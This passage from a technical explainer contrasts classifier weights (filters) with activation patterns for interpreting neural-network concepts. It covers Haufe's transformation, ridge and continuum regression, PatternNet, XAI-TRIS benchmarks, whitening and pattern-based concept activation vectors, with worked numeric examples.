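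With least squares or LDA, an analyst who wants only the direction of the pattern can calculate the difference of means without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that these two methods improve the estimate of the label but provide no more information about the features than examining each feature separately.

The pattern therefore also includes anything else that differs on average between the groups, such as brightness. To exclude this, Fel and colleagues assume that, in the data used to estimate the direction, the concept varies independently of the other concepts and the noise.

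The equivalence holds for the covariance with the label but not for the correlation, which also divides by each feature's standard deviation. Suppose a concept raises two features by 2 each, and their variances within a class are 1 and 9. Both features have a covariance of 1 with the label, but their correlations are 0.71 and 0.32, so the concept looks weaker in the noisier feature when measured by correlation.

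Haufe and colleagues also note that the correlation is more useful when a disturbance is so strong that even a slight chance association with the label produces a large covariance. If a feature has a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, its covariance is 2, twice that of the two features that carry the concept.

### What the classifier adds

Any two groups of photographs differ somewhat in their mean activations, even if the photographs were grouped at random. A classifier's accuracy on new examples shows whether the layer contains usable information about the concept, and Haufe and colleagues suggest using this accuracy to decide whether to interpret the pattern.

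In other cases there are no labels from which to calculate a difference of means. Independent component analysis, for example, searches without labels for filters whose outputs are statistically independent of one another. The theorem also gives the patterns for these filters.

The formula can also turn a known pattern into a filter, since w is proportional to Σₓ⁻¹p. This is useful when a concept appears in new data with different distractors. Suppose that in photographs from another clinic, the two features of the example rise together, with a covariance of +0.30 instead of −0.30. The pattern (1, 0) then gives the filter (1, −2), whereas the old filter (1, 2) would amplify the noise. Haufe and colleagues expect a filter computed this way to be better than one taken from the original data if the signal is the same in both datasets but the noise differs.

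### When the score is a poor estimate of the label

Support vector machines, logistic regression and any method with a penalty on the weights do not satisfy Σₓw = Cov(x, t) exactly. The pattern of their output can therefore differ from the pattern of the label. For two classes of equal size,

Σₓw = Σw + ¼(Δ·w)Δ

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The last term always points along Δ, or directly opposite. The term Σw shows how the features vary with the score among examples of the same class, and this variation is noise as far as the concept is concerned. For LDA, Σw also points along Δ, but for most other filters it pulls the pattern away.

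An extreme case is a useless classifier that scores the two clouds by x₂ alone, with weights (0, 1). Its pattern, (−2, 1), correctly describes the score, since x₁ tends to fall by 2 when x₂ rises by 1, but it has nothing to do with the concept. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) therefore advise caution with patterns from classifiers with low accuracy in their tutorial for brain researchers, *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*.

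Even a filter that points exactly along the concept direction can have a misleading pattern. In the heartbeat example, the electrodes recorded x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Let the signal s have a variance of 1 and the heartbeat d a variance of 25, so that

Σₓ = [26, 25; 25, 25]

The filter (1, −1) removes the heartbeat and has the correct pattern, (1, 0). The filter (1, 0) leaves the heartbeat in the score. Its pattern is (1, 0.96) because most of the variation in this score comes from the heartbeat, which affects both electrodes equally.

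When labels are available and the aim is to find the concept direction, the covariance between the activations and the label avoids this problem. The pattern of the output is the right choice for finding out what a particular classifier responds to, including its mistakes.

### What penalties on the weights do

Ridge regression, in its usual form, penalises λ times the squared length of the weights. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, gives the corresponding version of LDA:

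w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty adds λ to the variance in every direction. For the two clouds, the classifier without a penalty divided Δ's components in the noisiest and quietest directions by 1.11 and 0.057. Setting λ = 1 changes these divisors to 2.11 and 1.057, a ratio of about two. As λ grows, the ratio approaches one and the filter turns towards Δ.

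The table shows this for the two clouds. Each filter and pattern is scaled so that its first entry is 1. The last column gives the share of examples on the wrong side of a threshold at zero.

| λ | Filter | Pattern of the filter's score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.20) | (1, −0.04) | 1.8% |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | (1, −0.08) | 5.4% |
| 10 | (1, 0.03) | (1, −0.09) | 6.7% |
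| Limit of large λ | (1, 0) | (1, −0.09) | 6.9% |

The filter approaches the concept direction only by cancelling less noise, which increases the errors. Choosing λ for accuracy would keep it near zero here and give weights close to (1, 2). An analyst who wanted the limit could calculate the difference of means directly.

Meanwhile, the pattern of the score moves away from the concept direction. In the limit it becomes ΣₓΔ, which Haufe and colleagues describe as the difference of means smoothed by the covariance of the data. The pattern moves only about 5 degrees in this example, but in the heartbeat example the same limit gives the pattern (1, 0.96), which is 44 degrees from the concept direction.

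A lasso penalty sets many weights to zero, but the corresponding entries of the pattern can be nonzero. In the table, the filter (1, 0) uses one feature but its pattern has two nonzero entries, while the filter (1, 2) uses both features but its pattern has only one. Many zero weights therefore do not show that the concept affects few features.

A researcher who has reason to believe that the signal is confined to a few features can put the lasso penalty on the pattern instead of on the weights. Haufe and colleagues do this by adding the penalty to the regression of the activations on the score, which sets to zero the pattern entries of features that are only weakly related to the score. Whether this helps depends on whether that belief is correct.

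Haufe and colleagues still consider penalties indispensable when data are scarce, because a penalised classifier often recovers the signal more accurately on new data. The quality of the pattern depends on this accuracy, not on what the weights look like.

### A continuum from the filter to the difference of means

The ridge filters in the table belong to a larger family of directions known as continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. Fel and colleagues explain the family using two properties of a direction v of length 1. The predictivity, R², is the squared correlation between v·x and the label. The variance, V, measures how much the activations vary along v. Continuum regression chooses the direction that maximises

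R² × V^γ

where the number γ ≥ 0 sets the importance of the variance. At γ = 0 only predictivity counts, and the result is the filter of least squares or LDA. As γ grows without limit, only variance counts, and the result is the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

At γ = 1 the result is the difference of means. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so multiplying it by V leaves only the squared covariance with the label, whose own variance is 1 for classes of equal size. This squared covariance equals (v·Δ)²/4, and among all vectors of length 1, the one along Δ makes it largest. For the two clouds, the three directions compare as follows:

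| γ | Direction | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| Limit of large γ | (1, −0.10) | 0.68 | 3.30 | 2.23 |

The filter predicts the label best, but the activations vary little along it. *Functional continuum regression* (2019) expresses the same family with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the method is partial least squares, a regression method whose first direction is the covariance with the label.

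Jung proves that for every γ between 0 and 1, the direction is a ridge solution for some penalty λ. The path from (1, 2) to (1, 0) in the ridge table is therefore the part of the continuum between the filter and the difference of means. When Jung used cross-validation to choose γ for classifying real data, the best values lay between 0.2 and 2.19, so the most accurate classifier can lie away from the unpenalised filter, even beyond the difference of means. Because Jung chose γ for accuracy, these tests do not show which direction best represents a concept.

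### Changing coordinates

Suppose an analyst rescales or rotates the activations before training a classifier, replacing x by Bx, where B is a matrix with an inverse. Applying B to both sides of the forward model gives

Bx = (Bp)ŝ + Bε

so the pattern changes from p to Bp, just as an activation does. The filter has to change differently, because the classifier should give every example the same score as before. This requires the filter B⁻ᵀw, since the dot product of B⁻ᵀw and Bx is w·x.

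Multiplying the first feature by 1,000, as in the earlier example of units, turns the pattern (1, 0) into (1,000, 0) and the filter (1, 2) into (0.001, 2). The angle between them grows, but their dot product is still 1. A change of coordinates can therefore change cosine similarities, but not the dot product of a filter with a pattern.

When a classifier is trained on features rescaled to equal variance, converting back to the original units requires multiplying a pattern's entries by the features' standard deviations, but dividing a filter's entries by them. For the two clouds, the filter after rescaling was (1, 0.77). Dividing by the standard deviations, 1.01 and 0.39, recovers the original filter, (1, 2). Multiplying by them gives (1, 0.30), which is neither the filter nor the pattern.

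Whitening transforms the activations so that their covariance matrix is the identity. The filter and pattern then have the same direction, but their directions differ again when converted back to the original coordinates, because the conversion rule is different for each.

The effect of a ridge penalty also depends on the coordinates. If an analyst standardises the features and then applies a very large penalty, the filter approaches the difference of means in the standardised units. In the original units, this filter is the difference of means with each entry divided by the variance of its feature.

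### Calculating the pattern of a large layer

A layer with 25,088 features has a covariance matrix with about 629 million entries, while a thousand activations contain only about 25 million numbers. But the formula uses only the product Σₓw, which equals the covariance of each feature with the score.

Brain researchers already compute activation patterns this way. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* calculates the covariance between the model's predictions and the connections among 400 brain regions, then averages the results over 40 splits of the data. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* does the same for every voxel of a three-dimensional scan.

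The calculation uses only the model's predictions, so it does not require an explicit list of weights. *Multilayer meta-matching* applies it to kernel ridge regression, which can make predictions from the similarities between examples. A positive entry in the activation pattern means that predictions tend to be higher when the feature's value is higher.

The choice of examples matters when there are more features than examples. Jung used measurements of 2,530 genes from 56 patients with four subtypes of lung cancer, and found that without regularisation, all patients with the same subtype received identical scores. When a two-class classifier fits its training labels perfectly, its score equals the label on every training example. All filters that do this have the same pattern on those examples, proportional to the difference of means.

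The filters (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 7) all fit the two training examples (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and they all have the same pattern, (1, 1, 0). The analyst has to calculate the pattern on new examples to find out what a particular filter responds to beyond its training data.

The procedure for any set of activations and any filter w is as follows:

1. Calculate the score w·x for every activation. For logistic regression, use this score and not the probability. The constant b makes no difference.
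2. Subtract the mean score from every score.
3. Multiply each activation by its centred score, and average the resulting vectors. This gives Σₓw. There is no need to subtract the mean activation as well, because the centred scores add up to zero.
4. Divide by the average of the squared centred scores. This changes only the length of the vector. Grootswagers and colleagues include this step so that they can compare patterns from different moments of a recording.
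5. Check that the dot product of the result with w is 1.

A computer can process the activations in batches without having to store anything larger than a batch. Replacing the score with t and omitting the final check gives the pattern of the label instead.

For the eight invented activations in the band-aid example, the filter (1, −1) gave scores of 0, 2, 0 and 2 without a band-aid and 3, 5, 3 and 5 with one. The mean score is 2.5, so the centred scores are −2.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −0.5 without a band-aid, and 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5 with one. Multiplying each activation by its centred score and averaging the results gives (3.25, 0). Dividing this by the average squared centred score, which is also 3.25, gives the pattern (1, 0), the direction in which pasting in a band-aid moved each activation.

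## Tests of the transformation on brain recordings and image classifiers

The theorem gives every filter a unique pattern, but analysts estimate both from noisy data. Checking how accurate these estimates are requires data in which the signal's location is known. Haufe and colleagues simulated such data, and later researchers built similar tests for image classifiers.

### A simulation with a known pattern

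The simulation had 64 measurement channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared as two blobs of opposite sign, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped the signal in the upper left. The strength of the signal was the class label, +1 or −1, plus random noise. The simulated data combined 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% further noise, which was correlated between channels. Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, each with a different noise covariance matrix.

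On every dataset, they trained logistic regression with no penalty, a lasso (L1) penalty and a ridge (L2) penalty. They converted each filter into a pattern both by the formula and by a regression with a lasso penalty on the pattern. They also calculated each channel's covariance and correlation with the label. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the true signal pattern.

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
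|---|---|
| The six patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where only the distractor appears. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The per-channel correlation missed much of the signal in the upper left corner, because the distractor makes the channels there noisier.

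The covariance with the label did as well as the patterns, with no statistically significant differences between them. In a second set of 100 datasets, independent component analysis was used to find the signal without labels. Its filter again had false weights in the upper right corner, but its pattern closely resembled the true one.

The simulated data followed the linear forward model exactly and had about 16 samples per channel. A network layer with 25,088 features, sampled with a few hundred photographs, is a much harder case.

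### Single sources in the brain

Nobody knows the true patterns in a real electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, but estimates of them can be checked against physics. Electrical activity at one point in the brain spreads through the head and produces a smooth map of voltage on the scalp, so a vector that describes how a single source appears at the electrodes should look like such a map.

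Haufe and colleagues used a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes, made while a person sat in a car with his eyes closed and the engine off. Using a method that needs no labels, they extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second). They then searched a model of the head for the single source whose scalp map best fitted each component's pattern, and did the same for each filter. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

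The sources fitted to the patterns lay in central and occipital areas, which agrees with earlier research on rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The sources fitted to the filters lay at the very surface of the brain, and would have been placed in the skull or skin if the search had included those tissues. All five filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, although three of the components came from the back.

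A second example combined brain scans of a monkey with recordings from an electrode in its visual cortex. The filters looked noisy, but the patterns showed a smooth response in the tissue around the electrode. It peaked after 5 seconds and dipped at about 15, similar to the response earlier studies had described. This comparison is weaker than the EEG test because Haufe and colleagues made it by eye.

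### When the signal is strong

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe's examples have unusually weak signals. They took a resting-state recording from electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient, with 38 usable channels, and divided it into trials of two invented conditions. They added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, varying its strength from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the background and its extent from 2 channels to all 38.

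They trained an SVM and a multiple kernel learning classifier, which here learns a separate contribution for each channel, and ranked the channels by their weights. Channels without a signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak. These false positives rarely reached the top ten, especially if the signal was both strong and widespread. Multiple kernel learning produced fewer of them than the SVM. Testing each channel separately, the usual alternative to weight maps, also gave false positives once the signal strength exceeded 4.

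The SVM's weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 with the added signal. This rose to 0.84 when Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda averaged the absolute weights within each channel, but taking absolute values also hides any weight with the wrong sign. A widespread signal is not typical of real recordings of this kind, in which they usually see only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a condition.

A stronger signal does not by itself make a weight map safe to interpret. In LDA, it lengthens the difference of means Δ but does not turn it, so the direction of Σ⁻¹Δ stays the same. In the two-cloud example, the weights remain (1, 2) however far apart the clouds are. The safety of the map depends on how the noise is correlated across features, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda list the spatial correlation between channels among the things they did not vary. A stronger signal can still help when data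 are scarce. Their classifiers had 38,038 features and 116 trials, so chance differences between the conditions must have influenced the weights, and a strong signal outweighs such differences.

### Reproducibility across samples

The filters in Haufe's simulation varied far more across the 100 datasets than the patterns, because filters depend on the noise covariance, which differed in each dataset. Haufe and colleagues say they often see the same in practice. Even recordings of one person from a single session can give considerably different filters but fairly stable patterns, so it is safer to average patterns than filters.

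A vector can also be reproducible but wrong, so *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (Kia, 2016) separates two properties. Suppose we train a classifier on many resampled versions of a dataset and scale every weight vector to length 1. Reproducibility measures how closely these vectors agree with their mean direction, and representativeness measures how closely that mean direction agrees with the true one. If both are cosine similarities, with reproducibility averaged over the vectors, their product is the average cosine similarity between the individual vectors and the true direction.

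In *Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia and Passerini (2016) measured this average for the two clouds, taking (1, 0) as the true direction. They fitted a lasso classifier to each of 50 resampled datasets at several penalty strengths λ.

| λ | Accuracy | Average cosine similarity with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0.931 | 0.997 |
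| 500 | 0.929 | 1 |

The ideal filter (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with (1, 0), and the 50 filters agree closely with one another, so the 0.44 in the first row comes almost entirely from poor representativeness. A large enough penalty corrects the direction but lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Kia and Passerini propose choosing λ by the average of accuracy and this cosine similarity, which requires knowing the true direction or having a good substitute. Multiplying the accurate filter by the covariance matrix also gives (1, 0), without changing the classifier's accuracy.

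Kia accepts the theory behind the transformation but doubts its practical value, because small samples give poor estimates of a large covariance matrix. This objection is weaker for a single classifier, because computing its pattern does not require the full matrix. However, a classifier trained on a small sample may still extract the signal badly.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea from a single classifier to every neuron in a deep network. A neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w to produce an output y. They divide x into a signal, which accounts for the output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. Infinitely many divisions meet these two conditions, so the right one has to be learned from data.

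In their toy model with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1), the weights were (1, −1). If the signal has the value 1 and the distractor the value 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Three ways of estimating the signal give different results:

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the whole input | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Filter: w(w·x)/(w·w) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
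| Linear: p(w·x), with p = Cov(x, y)/Var(y) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

Only the linear estimator recovers the signal, and its vector p is Haufe's pattern. Several older explanation methods correspond to the other two estimators. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in its basic form, treats the whole input as signal, while DeConvNet and Guided BackProp are based on the assumption that the signal lies along the weights.

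Most neurons in image networks are followed by a rectifier, which replaces negative outputs with zero. The weights then need to cancel only the distractors that occur when the output is positive, and these can differ from the distractors in other inputs. The two-component estimator therefore uses one pattern for positive outputs and another for the rest. The first is

p₊ ∝ E₊(xy) − E₊(x)E(y)

where E₊ is the average over inputs that give a positive output and E is the average over all inputs. The length of p₊ is set so that w·p₊ = 1.

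Both new methods work backwards through the network, as in a gradient calculation, but replace the weights. PatternNet replaces them with the patterns and produces a picture of the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces them with w multiplied entry by entry with p₊, which gives each pixel's contribution to the output. In the toy example, multiplying the weights by the inputs, as basic LRP does, gives contributions of 3 and −2, while PatternAttribution gives 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, but the first includes the distractor.

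Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on the image network VGG-16, using 50,000 held-out images. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear regression could still recover the output from the remainder. The filter estimator removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The linear and two-component estimators removed much more. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers at the end of the network.

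This measure favours the linear and two-component estimators, which were fitted to leave no covariance between remainder and output. It also cannot reveal the flaws of the identity estimator, which leaves no remainder. The second test depends less on how the estimators were fitted. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the patches with their mean colour in order of estimated importance, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its original classification fell. The two-component estimator produced the fastest drop by a large margin. The linear estimator, the direct counterpart of Haufe's pattern, beat only a random order and did worse than the filter. Calculating an ordinary pattern for every neuron was therefore not enough to explain the whole network.

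### Benchmarks with suppressor variables

Unlike the two tests on VGG-16, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* compares explanations with a known answer. It uses constructed data in which all statistical dependencies are linear and known. The paper proposes that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which excludes suppressors. Most of the methods tested could not tell suppressors from important features. The methods tested included LRP, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, and two popular methods that explain any model from its inputs and outputs, LIME and SHAP. In theory, PatternNet should make this distinction on linear data, because its estimator reduces to Haufe's pattern when the relation between input and output is linear.

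A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Haufe and colleagues write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the recommended change may be to a suppressor, and changing a suppressor would not affect the real-world outcome that the model predicts.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, extends the test to non-linear problems. A network has to classify noisy images that contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, and a correct explanation should highlight only the pixels of these shapes. There are four problems:

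- In the linear problem, the network distinguishes a T from an L, each in a fixed position.
- In the multiplicative problem, the shape is multiplied with the background instead of added to it.
- In the rigid problem, the shapes can appear anywhere and in different rotations.
- In the XOR problem, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

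The background is independent noise, blurred noise or a natural image. Blurring creates suppressors because each pixel then contains information about the noise in its neighbours. The tested methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and simple edge detectors, which use no information about the network, sometimes performed better.

### Patterns for one prediction at a time

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution also showed weaknesses on *XAI-TRIS*. Their own method, PatternLocal, does not go through the network neuron by neuron. To explain the prediction for one image, it takes three steps:

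1. Fit a linear model that approximates the network's output for variations of the image, as LIME does. Its weights are the local filter.
2. Apply this filter to the training images to obtain a score for each, and weight each training image by its similarity to the image in question.
3. Regress every feature on the score, using these weights. The result is a local pattern: the weighted covariance of each feature with the score, divided by the weighted variance of the score plus a penalty.

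The regression uses the linear model's score rather than the true label, because using the label would explain the task instead of the network.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and the slopes of this product always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. LIME and similar methods generally give x₃ a nonzero weight. But the pattern's entry for x₃ is zero, because the covariance of x₃ with the score is the variance of d times w₁ − w₂ + w₃.

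This calculation uses the covariances of the unweighted data, and weighting changes them. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian, s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, and the weights fall off as a Gaussian of width h around the chosen input. The covariance of x₃ with the score is then the weighted variance of x₃ times w₃/(1 + h²). This covariance is close to zero if h is large, but if h is very small, the three features become almost uncorrelated and the pattern reverts to the local filter. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to capture the correlations, even though a narrower one would describe the network's local behaviour more closely.

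For the main test, Gjølbye and colleagues generated 40,000 *XAI-TRIS* images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks to at least 90% accuracy. They scored each explanation by the share of importance that fell outside the tetromino shapes, and by how much work it would take to move the importance to the right pixels. PatternLocal clearly beat all other methods on the XOR problem. On the rigid problem with blurred noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but edge detectors did as well or better because tetrominoes have sharp outlines.

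A second dataset contained 7,500 brain images with artificial lesions that have no clear edges. Edge detectors failed on these images, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which users wouldn't have in practice. PatternLocal also needs training images that resemble the image being explained and are aligned with it, so it suits standardised medical scans better than ordinary photographs.

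### Removing correlations before training

One could also whiten the data before training to remove the correlations between features that cause the problem. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 explanation methods on 8-by-8-pixel *XAI-TRIS* images. With the three best kinds of whitening, average performance on blurred noise rose almost to the level for independent noise. But the gains differed widely between explanation methods, and some methods did not benefit.

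They also examined a problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. After each of the four kinds of whitening, the best classifier still gave the second feature a nonzero weight. In the example with two clouds, sphering, a common form of whitening, replaces x₂ with 0.22x₁ + 2.85x₂, and the best weights for the new features are (1, 0.38). The second weight is justified because the new feature contains some of the signal from x₁, but displaying that weight at the position of the old feature is misleading.

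Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. For the two clouds, the first feature becomes x₁ + 2x₂, which is already the best score, so the second needs no weight. But on the images, partial regression was among the least effective techniques, perhaps because it leaves the features partly correlated.

Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening*, whitened only pairs of features they expected to be related based on anatomy. Their 280 features were the volumes of grey matter and fluid in 140 brain regions. They partly decorrelated the left and right versions of each region, and fully decorrelated the grey matter and fluid volumes within each region. They then trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty and converted the weights back to the original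 features.

Whitening hardly changed accuracy. The AUC went from 0.764 to 0.762 for bipolar disorder (861 participants) and from 0.817 to 0.810 for schizophrenia (604 participants). For bipolar disorder, whitening moved the fluid volumes of the third and fourth ventricles into the top seven features by weight and brought the ranking of regions closer to that of large meta-analyses. For schizophrenia, some important regions moved up, but the overall correlation with the meta-analyses remained insignificant.

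These changes come from the penalty, without which converting the weights back would return the original filter exactly. Petiton and colleagues expect that whitening all the features together would give results closely related to Haufe's patterns, but this depends on how the weights are converted back. They use the rule for filters for their pairs. For the two clouds, that rule would give (1, 2) again at any ridge penalty, and only the rule for patterns would give (1, 0).

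## Concept activation vectors computed as patterns

Converting weights into a pattern requires a trained classifier, but an analyst who has a concept label for every activation can instead regress the activations on the labels. Pahde and colleagues proposed computing CAVs this way in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They call the result a pattern-based CAV, or pattern-CAV.

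### Two regressions in opposite directions

Linear regression can produce both kinds of CAV from the same activations a and labels t. In the table, the example filter-CAV comes from ridge regression, and h denotes the pattern-CAV.

| | Filter-CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|
| What the regression predicts | The label from the activation | The activation from the label |
| Model | t ≈ w·a + b, where b is a number | a ≈ ht + c, where c is a vector |
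| What it minimises | The sum of (t − w·a − b)², plus λ times the squared length of w | The sum of the squared lengths of a − ht − c |
| Settings to choose | The type of classifier and λ | None |

Like the regression of the activations on the score, the second regression splits into a separate one-variable regression for each feature. Collecting the slopes in one vector gives

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

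When the label is binary, least squares predicts the mean of each group at that group's label value. The slope is therefore the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two label values. Labels of 0 and 1 give h = Δ, the difference of means, and labels of +1 and −1 give h = Δ/2.

For labels of +1 and −1, the covariance is 2q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the fraction of examples with the concept. Dividing it by Var(t) = 4q(1 − q) also gives Δ/2, so the pattern-CAV does not depend on how common the concept is in the dataset. For the eight invented activations in the band-aid example, these labels give h = (1.5, 0). Raising the label from −1 to +1 moves the predicted activation by 2h = (3, 0), as pasting in a band-aid did.

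The calculation does not require inverting a matrix, so it has a single answer even when a layer has far more features than there are examples. The regression form also works for labels with more than two values, such as the amount of brightness added to an image.

Pahde and colleagues prove that adding noise to a feature leaves the expected pattern-CAV unchanged if the noise has a mean of zero and is independent of the label. A finite sample still gives some error. With n₊ examples that show the concept and n₋ that do not, the error in an entry of Δ has a variance of σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where σ² is the variance of that feature within a group. For σ = 1 and 50 examples in each group, the standard deviation of the error is 0.2. When a concept is rare, most of the variance comes from the 1/n₊ term, so adding more examples without the concept helps little.

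### A distractor at different angles

Pahde and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two CAVs with simulated two-feature activations. The concept adds (1, 0) to an activation. Every activation also contains independent noise with variance σ² in each feature, and a distractor of variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Changing the angle τ rotates the distractor but does not change the concept's effect.

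To see how the filter reacts, fix its first weight at 1, so that the gap between the two groups' mean scores stays the same. The second weight that gives the score the least variance is

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

The table gives the results for σ² = 0.1. The last two columns compare the score's variance within a group when the score is the first feature alone and when it comes from the filter.

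| τ | Filter | Angle from the concept direction | Variance of feature 1 | Variance of the filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30° | (1, −0.51) | 27° | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 45° | (1, −0.83) | 40° | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 60° | (1, −1.24) | 51° | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 75° | (1, −1.50) | 56° | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 90° | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The distractor affects only the second feature at 0°, so the filter can exclude it. At 90° it affects only the first feature, and no choice of weights can remove it. At angles in between, the filter's direction differs from the concept direction because its weights cancel part of the distractor.

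The expected pattern-CAV points along (1, 0) at every angle. With 50 examples per group and τ = 45°, the second entry of the difference of means has a standard error of about 0.15, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 9 degrees, much smaller than the filter's 40 degrees.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs also tend to produce tilted weights. For logistic regression, a score with the same means but less variance has a higher expected likelihood. Their proof for SVMs assumes that a line separates the two groups and that the sample is large. With Gaussian noise, the groups will overlap in a large enough sample, so the proof applies only to samples of intermediate size.

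They repeated the experiment with 1,024 features, only one of which carried the concept. Besides the rotated noise, they added 100 distractors in randomly chosen features. The pattern-CAV stayed close to the concept direction as the noise rotated, while the SVM's weights moved away from it.

### What scaling does to each vector

The other main simulation leaves out the rotated distractor and multiplies the first feature by 1,000. In theory, the best filter should not rotate, because the remaining noise is independent and has equal variance in both features, so the best weights already lie along (1, 0).

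The filter changes direction because of sampling error. Suppose a sample gives the weights (1, 0.05), which are 3 degrees from the concept direction. After the change of units, they become (0.001, 0.05), which is 89 degrees away. The same change would turn a difference of means of (1, 0.05) into (1,000, 0.05), which is almost exactly in the concept direction.

This result depends on which feature the experimenter scales. Multiplying the second feature by 1,000 instead would turn the same difference of means into (1, 50), 89 degrees from the concept direction, because the scaling magnifies the chance difference between the groups. The filter would become (1, 0.00005), almost exactly the concept direction. The simulation shows that changing units affects filters and patterns in opposite ways, but not that patterns are more accurate in all units.

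Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern-CAV as "invariant under feature scaling", but their derivation shows that it is equivariant, meaning that its entry for a feature scales by the same factor as the feature. The true concept direction changes in the same way, so a pattern that is exactly right in one set of units is right in all of them. If a pattern contains an error, rescaling the features preserves the relative error in each nonzero entry but can change the pattern's angle to the concept direction.

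The Pearson correlation between each feature and the label is invariant, but a vector of these correlations is not a pattern and generally points in a different direction. In the earlier example, the concept raised two features by 2 each, changing the activations by (2, 2). The vector of correlations is (0.71, 0.32), which is 21 degrees from (2, 2).

### Paired images as a reference

Pahde and colleagues built three datasets to test CAVs on real networks. In these datasets, they control the concept and can compare each image with an altered copy.

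| Dataset | Images | Concept | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 skin images in 8 classes | A printed timestamp | 1% of melanoma images |
| Pediatric Bone Age | 12,611 X-rays of hands in 5 age groups | Increased brightness | 20% of images from the group aged 92 to 137 months |
| FunnyBirds | 6,000 synthetic birds in 10 classes | A beak or wing of a certain shape and colour | Every bird of the class that this part defines |

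The timestamp and the brightness give a network a shortcut, since each occurs in only one class. In FunnyBirds, a network can identify a bird's class only from the class-defining part, because all the other parts are random. Four of the ten classes have a particular yellow beak, and the other six have a red, green or blue wing in one of two shapes.

For the first two datasets, each pair consists of an image with the concept and the same image without it. For FunnyBirds, the second image shows the same bird with its class-defining part replaced by a randomly chosen alternative. The pair's reference direction is the difference between the two activations, as with the pasted band-aids. In FunnyBirds, this direction describes the change from one part to another, such as from one yellow beak to a different yellow beak, rather than the addition of a beak.

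Pahde and colleagues define a CAV's alignment as its average cosine similarity to these reference directions. They separately use the AUC to measure how well the CAV detects the concept.

### Alignment and separation

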